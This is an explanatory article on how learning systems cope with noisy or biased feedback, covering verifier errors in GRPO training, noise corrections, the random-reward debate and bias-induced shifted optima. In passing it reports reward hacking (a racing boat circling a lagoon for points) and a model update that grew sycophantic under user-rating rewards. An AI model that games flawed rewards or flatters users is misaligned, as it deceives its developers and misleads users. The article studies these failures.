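# Learning from corrupted or misleading feedback: how errors accumulate and when a learner recovers

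## Basic terms of feedback, error and recovery

A learning system improves by feedback. It makes a prediction or takes an action, receives a signal about how well it did, and adjusts itself so as to do better by that signal the next time. The signal may be a label in a dataset, a numerical reward, or a person's judgement that one answer beats another, and each of these can be wrong. The study of learning from corrupted or misleading feedback asks which errors cancel out as data accumulate, which become part of what the system has learned, and when a system that has formed a false belief gives it up. ("Belief" here means no more than an estimate on which the system acts.)

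Such errors are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi's survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human verdicts on the steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unwittingly gave extra reward to metaphors about goblins and other creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. In an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. This was one of several changes that, in the company's early assessment, may have helped make the model sycophantic, or prone to flattery and agreement.

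### The learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because this brings more reward. A learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Learning a policy from rewards by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

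The thermostat's switching changes the temperature of the room, and so changes its next reading. An image classifier works through a fixed set of labelled photographs, and its answers do not affect which one comes next. Language models fall in between. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, the prompts come from a dataset and the model's response does not determine the next prompt. But the model writes the responses that are scored, so a change in its habits changes which behaviour gets feedback. A learner with this kind of influence can drift towards behaviour for which the signal is wrong, or avoid behaviour that would reveal the error.

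### True and observed reward

Suppose a thermostat is rewarded for keeping the room at 70°F, but its thermometer reads five degrees too high. It then receives full reward for holding the room at 65°F and will learn to do that. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward, which the designers intend, from the observed reward, which the learner receives. In each state $s$, a corruption function maps the true reward $\dot r$ to the observed reward $\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$. Where the feedback is sound, the function returns its input unchanged. In their example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the function returns the maximum reward there, whatever the true reward is.

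A real example is the boat-racing program in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The program found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over. Its observed reward was high, but it lost every race.

A learner's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy. A learner that sees only observed reward cannot in general calculate its own regret, just as the boat's score did not show that anything was wrong.

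### Scoring a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing responses. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which response evaluators prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. According to Lambert, this score is at best a proxy for the real aim, so trainers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point.

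Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with a verifier. The verifier is a program, or sometimes another model, that marks a response right or wrong. For example, it may compare a final answer with a key or run code against tests.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that developers often use for RLVR. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

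Because GRPO compares responses within a group, one wrong verdict affects the advantage of every response in the group. Suppose the model writes four responses, only one of them correct, and the verifier accepts only that one. The correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong responses, both accepted responses have an advantage of 1. Training then reinforces the wrong response as much as the correct one, and reinforces the correct one less than it would have without the error.

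A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. Gupta and Joshi give examples of both errors. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and some language models acting as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

### Random and systematic error

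Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. An error is systematic, also called bias, if it depends on features of the question or the response, such as a keyword, a format, or closeness to the correct answer.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only whether the option it chose succeeded. For example, a learner might choose between option A, whose true success rate is 60%, and option B, whose true success rate is 50%. If the reports of success are truthful, about 130 trials of each option give the learner a 95% chance of ranking A first.

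If a careless reporter flips each outcome with probability 0.2, A's observed rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, while B's stays at 50%. A is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk from ten points to six. This factor of 0.6 is the reporter's Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The learner can still overcome the error with enough data, but because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, it needs about 2.8 times as many, or some 370 of each option.

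Suppose instead that the reporter is honest about A but reports a quarter of B's failures as successes. B's observed rate is then 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%, against 60% for A. The chance that B looks better is about 64% after 100 trials of each option, 87% after 1,000 and over 99.9% after 10,000, so more data make the learner surer of the wrong choice. Every 1,000 trials of B produce on average 100 fewer successes than A would, a regret of 100, although the reported results show 25 more.

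The biased reporter makes fewer errors than the random flips do. If the learner tries both options equally often, the random flips falsify 20% of all reports and the biased reporter only 6.25%. The biased reporter misleads the learner because its errors depend on the option. If it reported a quarter of all failures as successes, A's as well as B's, then A would show 70% and B 62.5%, and the learner would still choose correctly even though all the errors pointed in one direction. That error is random in the sense of Egashira and colleagues, since its probability depends only on the true outcome. An error that affects only B must also be frequent enough to mislead the learner, since B catches up with A only when a fifth of B's failures are reported as successes.

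### Static and dynamic bias

A persistent bias is a systematic error that continues throughout training. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides biases into static ones, which do not depend on the learner's state, and dynamic ones, which do. The reporter who always hides a quarter of B's failures has a static bias.

The bias becomes dynamic if the share of B's failures that the reporter misreports as successes is half the share of recent trials that went to B. A learner that divides its trials evenly then sees B succeed 62.5% of the time, as before, and shifts towards it. Once the learner tries only B, half of B's failures are misreported and B's apparent success rate rises to 75%. A learner that began by giving B only one trial in five would instead see a rate of 55% and move towards A, which reduces the error. The same reporter can therefore lead the learner to either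 option, depending on whether B's initial share of the trials is above or below 40%.

A static bias can also produce a changing error rate. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier accepts any response containing a certain word, its false positive rate can rise during training because the policy may learn to use that word.

Feedback can also mislead when all of it is accurate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a fire detector whose training photographs are all labeled correctly but mostly show fires after the fire engines have arrived. The model might learn to look for fire engines and miss a fire that has just started.

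### Three senses of recovery

In the two-option example, the learner has recovered when it goes back to choosing A. Whether it can do so depends on what happens to the reporter, and "recovery" covers three situations that need different remedies.

**Recovery while the bias continues.** The reporter goes on hiding a quarter of B's failures, and the learner sees only the reports. If B succeeds 50% of the time, these reports look the same as accurate reports of a B that succeeds 62.5% of the time, so the learner can't distinguish the two cases however much data it collects. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this. For every world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and a different corruption function produces the same observations. A learner cannot tell which of the two it is in, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the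 two worlds always add up to the same total. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

The theorem rules out recovery for a learner that can assume nothing about the error, but a learner that knows something about it may recover. If the learner knew that a quarter of B's failures were reported as successes, it could calculate B's true success rate as (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. Weaker knowledge can also help, such as a corruption budget, which is a limit on the total amount by which rewards have been altered.

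**Recovery after the bias has ended.** Suppose the reporter becomes honest after 1,000 trials of each option. A learner that averages all its reports equally estimates B at 62.5% at that point, so it keeps choosing B, and the truthful reports lower the average. After about 250 of them, the average falls below 60% and the learner switches to A. If the misreporting had lasted for 10,000 trials, the switch would have taken about 2,500 truthful reports.

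This works because the learner kept choosing the option it was wrong about. If the reporter had instead hidden a quarter of A's successes, A would have shown a success rate of 45%, against an accurately reported 50% for B. A learner that always takes the option with the better record would then stop trying A. Even after the reporter turned honest, the learner would get no new reports about A to correct the old figure, so the mistake could last indefinitely. To recover, such a learner has to try the option it thinks is worse from time to time, which is called exploration.

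**Recovery through new outside evidence.** The reporter still reports a quarter of B's failures as successes, but someone now checks B independently. Of 1,000 trials of B, 625 are reported as successes, and one in five of those (125) is false. An inspector who rechecks 50 of B's reported successes will find about ten false ones. Three would be enough to bring the learner's estimate of B below its estimate of A, and if the learner discounts B's record by the full fifth, it arrives at the true 50%. The learner can thus correct an error with 50 checked outcomes that it could not correct with 10,000 unchecked ones, even if the reporter keeps misreporting.

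The check only helps if it is made where the error is. An inspector who checked A's reports would find them all correct, and B would stay at 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues found the same in a synthetic search problem. The learner had wrongly ranked one region second, and a few true observations from that region corrected the ranking, while true observations from random places did not. However, the researchers knew beforehand which belief was false, so they knew where to look.

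## Random errors in labels and rewards

A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or as legitimate. Suppose that people get each mark wrong with the same probability $\rho$, whatever the email contains. A rule that misclassifies a share $e$ of the emails then disagrees with the marks on a share

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

of them. If 30% of the marks are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 34%. The perfect rule still comes out ahead, so a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will find it, given enough emails. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that this works for a finite set of rules at any flip rate below one half. The number of examples in their guarantee grows with $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, which is 6.25 at a flip rate of 30% and 100 at 45%. At 50%, every rule disagrees with half the marks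 and there is nothing to learn from. Above 50%, the worst rule looks best.

Labelling errors are often more common in one class than another. Suppose people overlook 60% of the spam but never label a legitimate email as spam. Most spam is then labelled legitimate, so a filter that minimises disagreements with the labels lets everything through. The labels still hold information, since spam is sometimes labelled as spam and legitimate email never is. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 that a learner can use this information if it knows both error rates and changes its loss, the penalty for each prediction, accordingly (recounted in El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, *Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025).

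Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate (legitimate email marked as spam) and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate (spam marked as legitimate). For a given prediction, let $\ell_1$ be the penalty if the email is truly spam and $\ell_0$ the penalty if it is not. With $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, the corrected penalty is

$$\frac{(1-\rho^+)\,\ell_1 - \rho^-\,\ell_0}{J} \ \text{ if marked spam,} \qquad \frac{(1-\rho^-)\,\ell_0 - \rho^+\,\ell_1}{J} \ \text{ if marked legitimate.}$$

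Suppose a spam filter's training labels have a false positive rate of 0.2 (legitimate email labeled as spam) and a false negative rate of 0.3 (spam labeled as legitimate). When the filter predicts "spam", its true loss is 0 if the email is spam and 1 if it is legitimate. The corrected loss is −0.6 if the email is labeled as spam and 1.4 if it is labeled as legitimate. Spam is labeled correctly 70% of the time, so the average corrected loss on spam is 0.7 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0. On legitimate email, the average is 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1. The corrected loss is called unbiased because these averages equal the true losses.

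The method works whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1, even if one of them is above one half. However, individual penalties vary more than the true ones, and this variation grows without limit as $J$ approaches zero. The learner therefore needs more data to average it out.

### From labels to rewards

A verifier in RLVR makes the same two kinds of error, but training on its verdicts also changes the model's later responses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed this for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. They consider one prompt and let $p$ be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. Youden's $J$ is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, $1-\rho^-$, minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts, $\rho^+$.

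Averaged over correct and wrong responses, the verifier accepts a share $q = (1-\rho^-) - Jp$. The rewards are all 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. When GRPO computes advantages, subtracting the group's average shifts correct and wrong responses alike, so in a large group the mean advantage of the correct ones exceeds that of the wrong ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

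This gap drives learning. Training adjusts the log-odds of a wrong answer, and the average adjustment is proportional to the gap times $p(1-p)$, because a group teaches little if nearly all its responses are of one kind. A change in the log-odds in turn moves $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate $\eta$, the share of wrong responses therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

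The earlier example had a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, so $J$ is 0.5. If the model answers wrongly half the time, the verifier accepts 45% of responses and $\sigma$ is about 0.497. An accepted response then has an advantage of about 1.11 and a rejected one about −0.90. The verifier accepts 70% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, so their average advantages are +0.50 and −0.50, a gap of about 1. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2, so the errors cut the learning speed roughly in half.

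Everything in the equation except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J$ is above zero, wrong responses become rarer, and $p$ tends to 0.
- If $J$ is zero, the verifier accepts wrong responses as often as correct ones, and $p$ has no tendency to move either way.
- If $J$ is below zero, wrong responses become more common, and $p$ tends to 1.

Rad and colleagues also allow for several kinds of correct and wrong responses to a prompt. This adds a positive factor to the equation, which changes how fast $p$ moves but not its direction. Even with a perfect verifier, $p$ stays at 1 if the model never produces a correct response, because there is nothing to reinforce.

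As long as $J$ is positive, a noisy verifier leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one and only takes longer. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps, but their equation gives this figure only around $p = 0.5$. By that equation, the noisy run in the example above takes about 2.4 times as long as the clean one to get from 50% wrong responses to 10%, and about five times as long to get to 1%. The slowdown grows because when a perfect verifier rejects only a few responses in a hundred, $\sigma$ is small and each of them gets a large negative advantage. A verifier with false negatives keeps rejecting correct responses too, so $\sigma$ stays large and the few wrong responses get a smaller negative advantage.

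### Experiments with known error rates

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. Each group had eight responses, and they used no KL penalty. Every run made two passes through the data, or 1,410 updates, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

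| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of $J$ in every row. The runs stopped while noisy and clean training still differed in accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether the two would end at the same accuracy. The collapse in the last row is faster than the equation suggests for such a weak negative signal. One possible cause they mention is that the training software gives zero reward to responses that exceed the length limit, which adds false negatives and would push the effective $J$ further below zero.

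At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The early stage of training explains this better than the late stage, which Rad and colleagues point to, because their formulas for the late stage favour the verifier with no false negatives, and that verifier did worse. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. The verifier with only false negatives accepts very few responses, so each accepted response gets a large advantage, and all of them are correct. The benefit shrinks in groups of eight, because about 73% of the groups would contain no accepted response and so provide no training signal, which fits the small difference in the table.

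Other experiments flip every verdict on some questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues did this for 40% of the training questions, so the model was rewarded for wrong answers to them. They trained with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. $J$ averaged 0.2 over all questions but was −1 on the flipped ones, so a model that learned each question separately would have got those wrong. Evidently, what Qwen learned from the other 60% carried over to the flipped questions. With half the questions flipped, the average $J$ was zero and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

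Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the same study. It collapsed with 30% of the questions flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

It also matters whether the errors fall on whole groups or on single responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because many groups consist entirely of wrong responses. If the verifier flips every response in such a group, the rewards are still equal and the model learns nothing from it. But if it wrongly accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the update reinforces it.

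El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest losses. They trained five small models on mathematics with randomly flipped verdicts, using runs of fixed length and a KL penalty. These comparisons used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Noise lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the error rates. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least, going from 52.76% to 52.56%, and Llama-3.2-1B lost the most, falling from 65.69% to 34.98% under heavier noise. The error rates do not explain the whole range, since Qwen3-4B fell from 52.24% to 24.87% with the same rates and benchmark as Llama-3.2-3B.

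### Why noise can lower the final accuracy

These losses don't contradict "rate, not fate", because that claim is about training without a KL penalty or a time limit. If all runs are equally long, a slower learner ends with lower accuracy, even though it would eventually reach the same accuracy as a faster one.

When training includes a KL penalty, noise also lowers the model's final accuracy, and training for longer does not make up the difference. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point with a fixed strength, while noise weakens the reward that pulls it away. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the accuracy at which the two balance is strictly lower with noise than without, and Rad and colleagues reach the same result when they add the penalty to their equation.

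For Dr. GRPO, the balance puts the odds of a correct response at their starting value times $e^{J/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A model that starts at 50% with $\beta = 0.25$ reaches 98% with a perfect verifier ($J = 1$) and 88% with $J = 0.5$. But the effect depends heavily on the weight. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained with a weight of 0.001. At that value the formula puts both endpoints at practically 100%, so it can't explain a large loss when the penalty is that weak.

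Part of the loss in accuracy in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments may come from the lack of clipping in their main runs. Developers usually clip updates, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. Gupta and Joshi note that when El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, accuracy under noise rose by about six points. But clipping did not remove the need for a correction.

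The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is harder to reconcile with the theory. A short run or a KL penalty can limit how much a model improves, but when $J$ is positive, neither should make the model worse than it was at the start.

The equation describes the average update, but real updates come from a few sampled responses and fluctuate around that average, which may matter here. As $J$ shrinks, the useful part of the update shrinks too, but the fluctuations stay about the same size. Rad and colleagues compare them to genetic drift, in which chance alone makes a trait more or less common in a small population. If the model by chance stops producing correct responses to a prompt, later rewards can't bring them back.

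The equation also treats each prompt separately, although all prompts share the same network. This sharing helped Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from clean questions how to answer the flipped ones, but it can also spread damage. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, noisy rewards lowered its scores on other subjects, while clean rewards caused no such decline. With noisy rewards, its score fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

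### Correcting the update

If the error rates are known, a trainer can apply Natarajan and colleagues' idea to rewards. Cai and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, an accepted response now gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. A correct response averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 and a wrong one 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which are the true rewards. The trainer has to know both error rates, and overestimating them makes the divisor too small and the corrected rewards too large.

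The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives an accepted response a weight of $\rho^-$ and a rejected one a weight of $\rho^- - 1$, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is then zero for correct responses and −0.5, or $-J$, for wrong ones. On average, training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct responses become more likely because probabilities must add up to one. The correction doesn't divide by $J$, so the weights stay small even when the verifier is poor.

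If the errors are random, the uncorrected rewards already move the average update in the right direction, and neither correction changes that direction. The corrections do change the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty and the behaviour of small batches. In Dr. GRPO, for example, subtracting the group's average cancels the $-\rho^+$ in the formula, so the backward correction only divides by $J$, which makes the reward part of each update larger. In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this rescaling too. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the standard deviation, while El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

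El Mansouri and colleagues found that corrected runs with Dr. GRPO did better than uncorrected ones at every error rate they tried. At a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 59.84% to 71.04%. The model reached only 65.69% with clean rewards, so removing noise cannot fully explain the gain. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, which helps the model generalise. The larger updates could be another reason.

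The gains are smaller with natural errors, where the trainer has to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and sent about 10% of the responses it rejected to a small language model, which estimated how many were correct. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. Overturning the rejections that the small model classified as wrong, without applying the correction, lowered accuracy in three of the four models.

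El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models on a fifth of the training data. Correcting for these errors improved performance by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They made wrong answers for the estimate by altering numbers in correct solutions or putting bugs into working code. These artificial mistakes may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than a policy's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false positive rate too low or too high.

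Both methods assume that errors are random and lose their guarantee when they are not, but they can still help. In one test, Cai and colleagues made the verifier reject 5% of correct responses in a standard format and 45% of those in a riskier one, such as decimals. The verifier accepted 20% of incorrect responses throughout. Without correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

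Correcting for the average error rate can be good enough here. If both formats are equally common, the average false negative rate is 25%. The backward correction then gives a correct response an average reward of about 1.36 in the standard format and 0.64 in the risky one, while a wrong response averages 0. This gives the model an undue preference for the standard format, but correct responses still earn higher rewards than wrong ones.

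That ordering no longer holds if the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong response. Such a response would have a corrected value of about 1.45, higher than any correct response's, and the correction would make the model learn it faster. The method also fails when wrong answer keys match the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on such labels when Zhu and Kang tried it, even with the true error rates.

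### The dispute over random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. This is surprising because random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so they should not improve a model. The Llama and OLMo 2 models in the study improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

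Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Random rewards raise the probability of each response about as often as they lower it, so these changes should cancel out. Clipping limits some of the changes, and if it does so unevenly, the remaining effect reinforces habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code, a habit that helps it on these problems.

Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, hypothesizing that random or incorrect rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

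Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from, and argue that under random rewards clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. They also find gains in models outside the Qwen family, and believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, although they acknowledge the model may have seen problems close to the test set. They think the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is to begin with.

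Newer evidence also weakens the claim that only Qwen models benefit from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was sharply different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training contained no real problems, so the model cannot have learned answers from it. More likely, the instruction prompted the model to use a way of working it already knew, and some of the random updates made it do so more often.

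Random rewards do not always help, even with a Qwen model. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points from a verifier whose false positive and false negative rates were both 0.5, which made its verdicts random. The effect of random rewards seems to depend on the model's existing abilities and on the prompt. An increase in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from a noisy verifier, unless training with random rewards fails to produce the same increase. Gupta and Joshi recommend making this comparison and testing on problems newer than the model.

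## Where learning settles under persistent bias

Random errors mainly slow a learner down as long as the verifier's $J$ is positive, but a persistent bias changes where the learner ends up. Suppose the thermostat whose thermometer reads five degrees too high adjusts the room temperature $T$ in small steps to reduce a loss, half the squared distance from 70°F. The slope of the true loss is $T - 70$, but the thermometer reads $T + 5$, so the thermostat follows the slope $(T - 70) + 5$. This is zero at 65°F, so the thermostat stops there, although the true slope is −5.

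### The shifted fixed point

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves the learner's parameters $\theta$ a small step against the gradient, or slope, of a loss $L$. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a constant bias $b$ in the gradient, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + b\big).$$

The parameters stop changing where $\nabla L(\theta) = -b$. The gradient is zero at the true optimum, so a nonzero bias makes the learner stop somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner reaches this shifted point if the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and the learning rate is small enough. This holds even if the bias varies at first, as long as it converges to $b$.

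For a quadratic loss $L = \frac{a}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, the whole course of learning has a simple formula. Here $\theta^*$ is the true optimum and $a$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. The learner's distance from its final resting point after $t$ steps is

$$\theta_t - \Big(\theta^* - \frac{b}{a}\Big) = (1-\eta a)^t\,\Big[\theta_0 - \Big(\theta^* - \frac{b}{a}\Big)\Big].$$

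If $\eta a$ lies between 0 and 2, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the learner ends up $b/a$ away from the optimum. The learning rate affects how quickly it gets there, but neither the learning rate nor the training time changes this final distance. Random noise in the gradient instead makes the learner jitter around the true optimum. A smaller learning rate reduces that jitter, but not the displacement caused by bias.

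Halving the curvature doubles how far the same bias displaces the learner. A bias therefore does the most damage to whatever the rest of the training data determine only weakly.

A constant bias $b$ in the gradient has the same effect as adding $b\theta$ to the loss, and gradient descent minimises this altered loss correctly. The observed gradient goes to zero and the parameters settle, just as they would in unbiased training, so the learner cannot detect the displacement from its own measurements.

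Whether true performance gets worse during learning depends on the starting point. If the room starts at 50°F, it warms towards 65°F and the true loss falls throughout, so performance plateaus below the best possible level. If it starts at 80°F, the true loss falls to zero as the room cools to 70°F, then rises as the room cools further towards 65°F. Stopping early would help in the second case, but the thermostat's own readings don't show when to stop.

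A dynamic bias can increase the displacement. Suppose the thermometer's error is five degrees plus half a degree for every degree the room is below 70°F. At 65°F it reads 72.5°F, so the thermostat keeps cooling until the room reaches 60°F, twice as far from the target as with a constant five-degree error. If the error grew by a full degree for every degree of cooling, the thermometer would read 75°F at any room temperature and the thermostat would never stop cooling.

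In these simple cases, the learner recovers once the bias ends. Setting $b = 0$ in the formula above shows that it returns to $\theta^*$ at the same rate at which it left. The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so the proof does not cover its displacement or its return. Experiments are needed to test whether a network behaves similarly.

### Reward errors that do no harm

A systematic error in the reward matters only if it changes which policy has the highest total reward. Doubling every reward does not change this, and neither does adding the same amount to every policy's total.

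One such error is potential-based shaping. It starts from an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, for each state $s$. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, its reward changes by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Over an episode of $n$ steps, these changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

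because all the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and no policy can influence its starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best. Consider the boat that circled in a lagoon. If it had lost as many points for leaving a target as it gained for reaching it, circling would have earned it nothing. Since it kept the points, circling paid.

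Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy then gains the same total. If the learner's behaviour affects the length, the constant can change which policy earns the most. A robot that receives 10 points for leaving a maze and, by mistake, 1 point for every step inside it can earn more by staying in. A negative constant favours policies that end the episode early.

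In GRPO, an error that adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does no harm, because subtracting the group's average reward cancels it out.

### Experiments with robots

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real networks settle on the wrong solution by training them on correct feedback and then introducing a known bias. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and measured true performance separately.

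In the reinforcement learning experiments, two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, learned to move forward. Hopper trained with PPO on true rewards for a million steps, and then the researchers lowered its reward by 1 at every step. Its true return (its total true reward per episode) averaged 3,193 before the change. At the end of the biased stage, which lasted between 250,000 and a million steps, it was between 1,862 and 2,250, a drop of 30% to 42% with no steady trend over time.

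Even a constant shift in reward can do harm in Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. The standard reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays upright, and a shift of −1 cancels it exactly. That leaves forward speed as almost the only source of reward, so the learner may accept a higher risk of falling to move faster. The drop in true return may therefore simply show PPO learning a different task. Repeating the experiment with episodes of fixed length would test this, since the same shift should then do no harm.

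The sudden change could also have disturbed training. PPO uses a second network to predict future rewards, and with this experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a shift of −1 makes those predictions up to 100 points too high. But that would better explain a temporary dip than a loss that remained after a million steps.

In another experiment, the researchers left the rewards unchanged and flipped the signs of PPO's advantages with probability $p$, so some good actions counted as bad and some bad actions counted as good. The table shows the change in true return since the end of the clean stage.

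| Robot | $p$ | 250,000 biased steps | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.3 | −9% | +1% | −21% |
| Hopper | 0.5 | −53% | −56% | −84% |
| Hopper | 0.7 | −89% | −95% | −98% |
| Walker2d | 0.3 | +6% | +9% | +15% |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | −10% | −30% | −44% |
| Walker2d | 0.7 | −50% | −86% | −98% |

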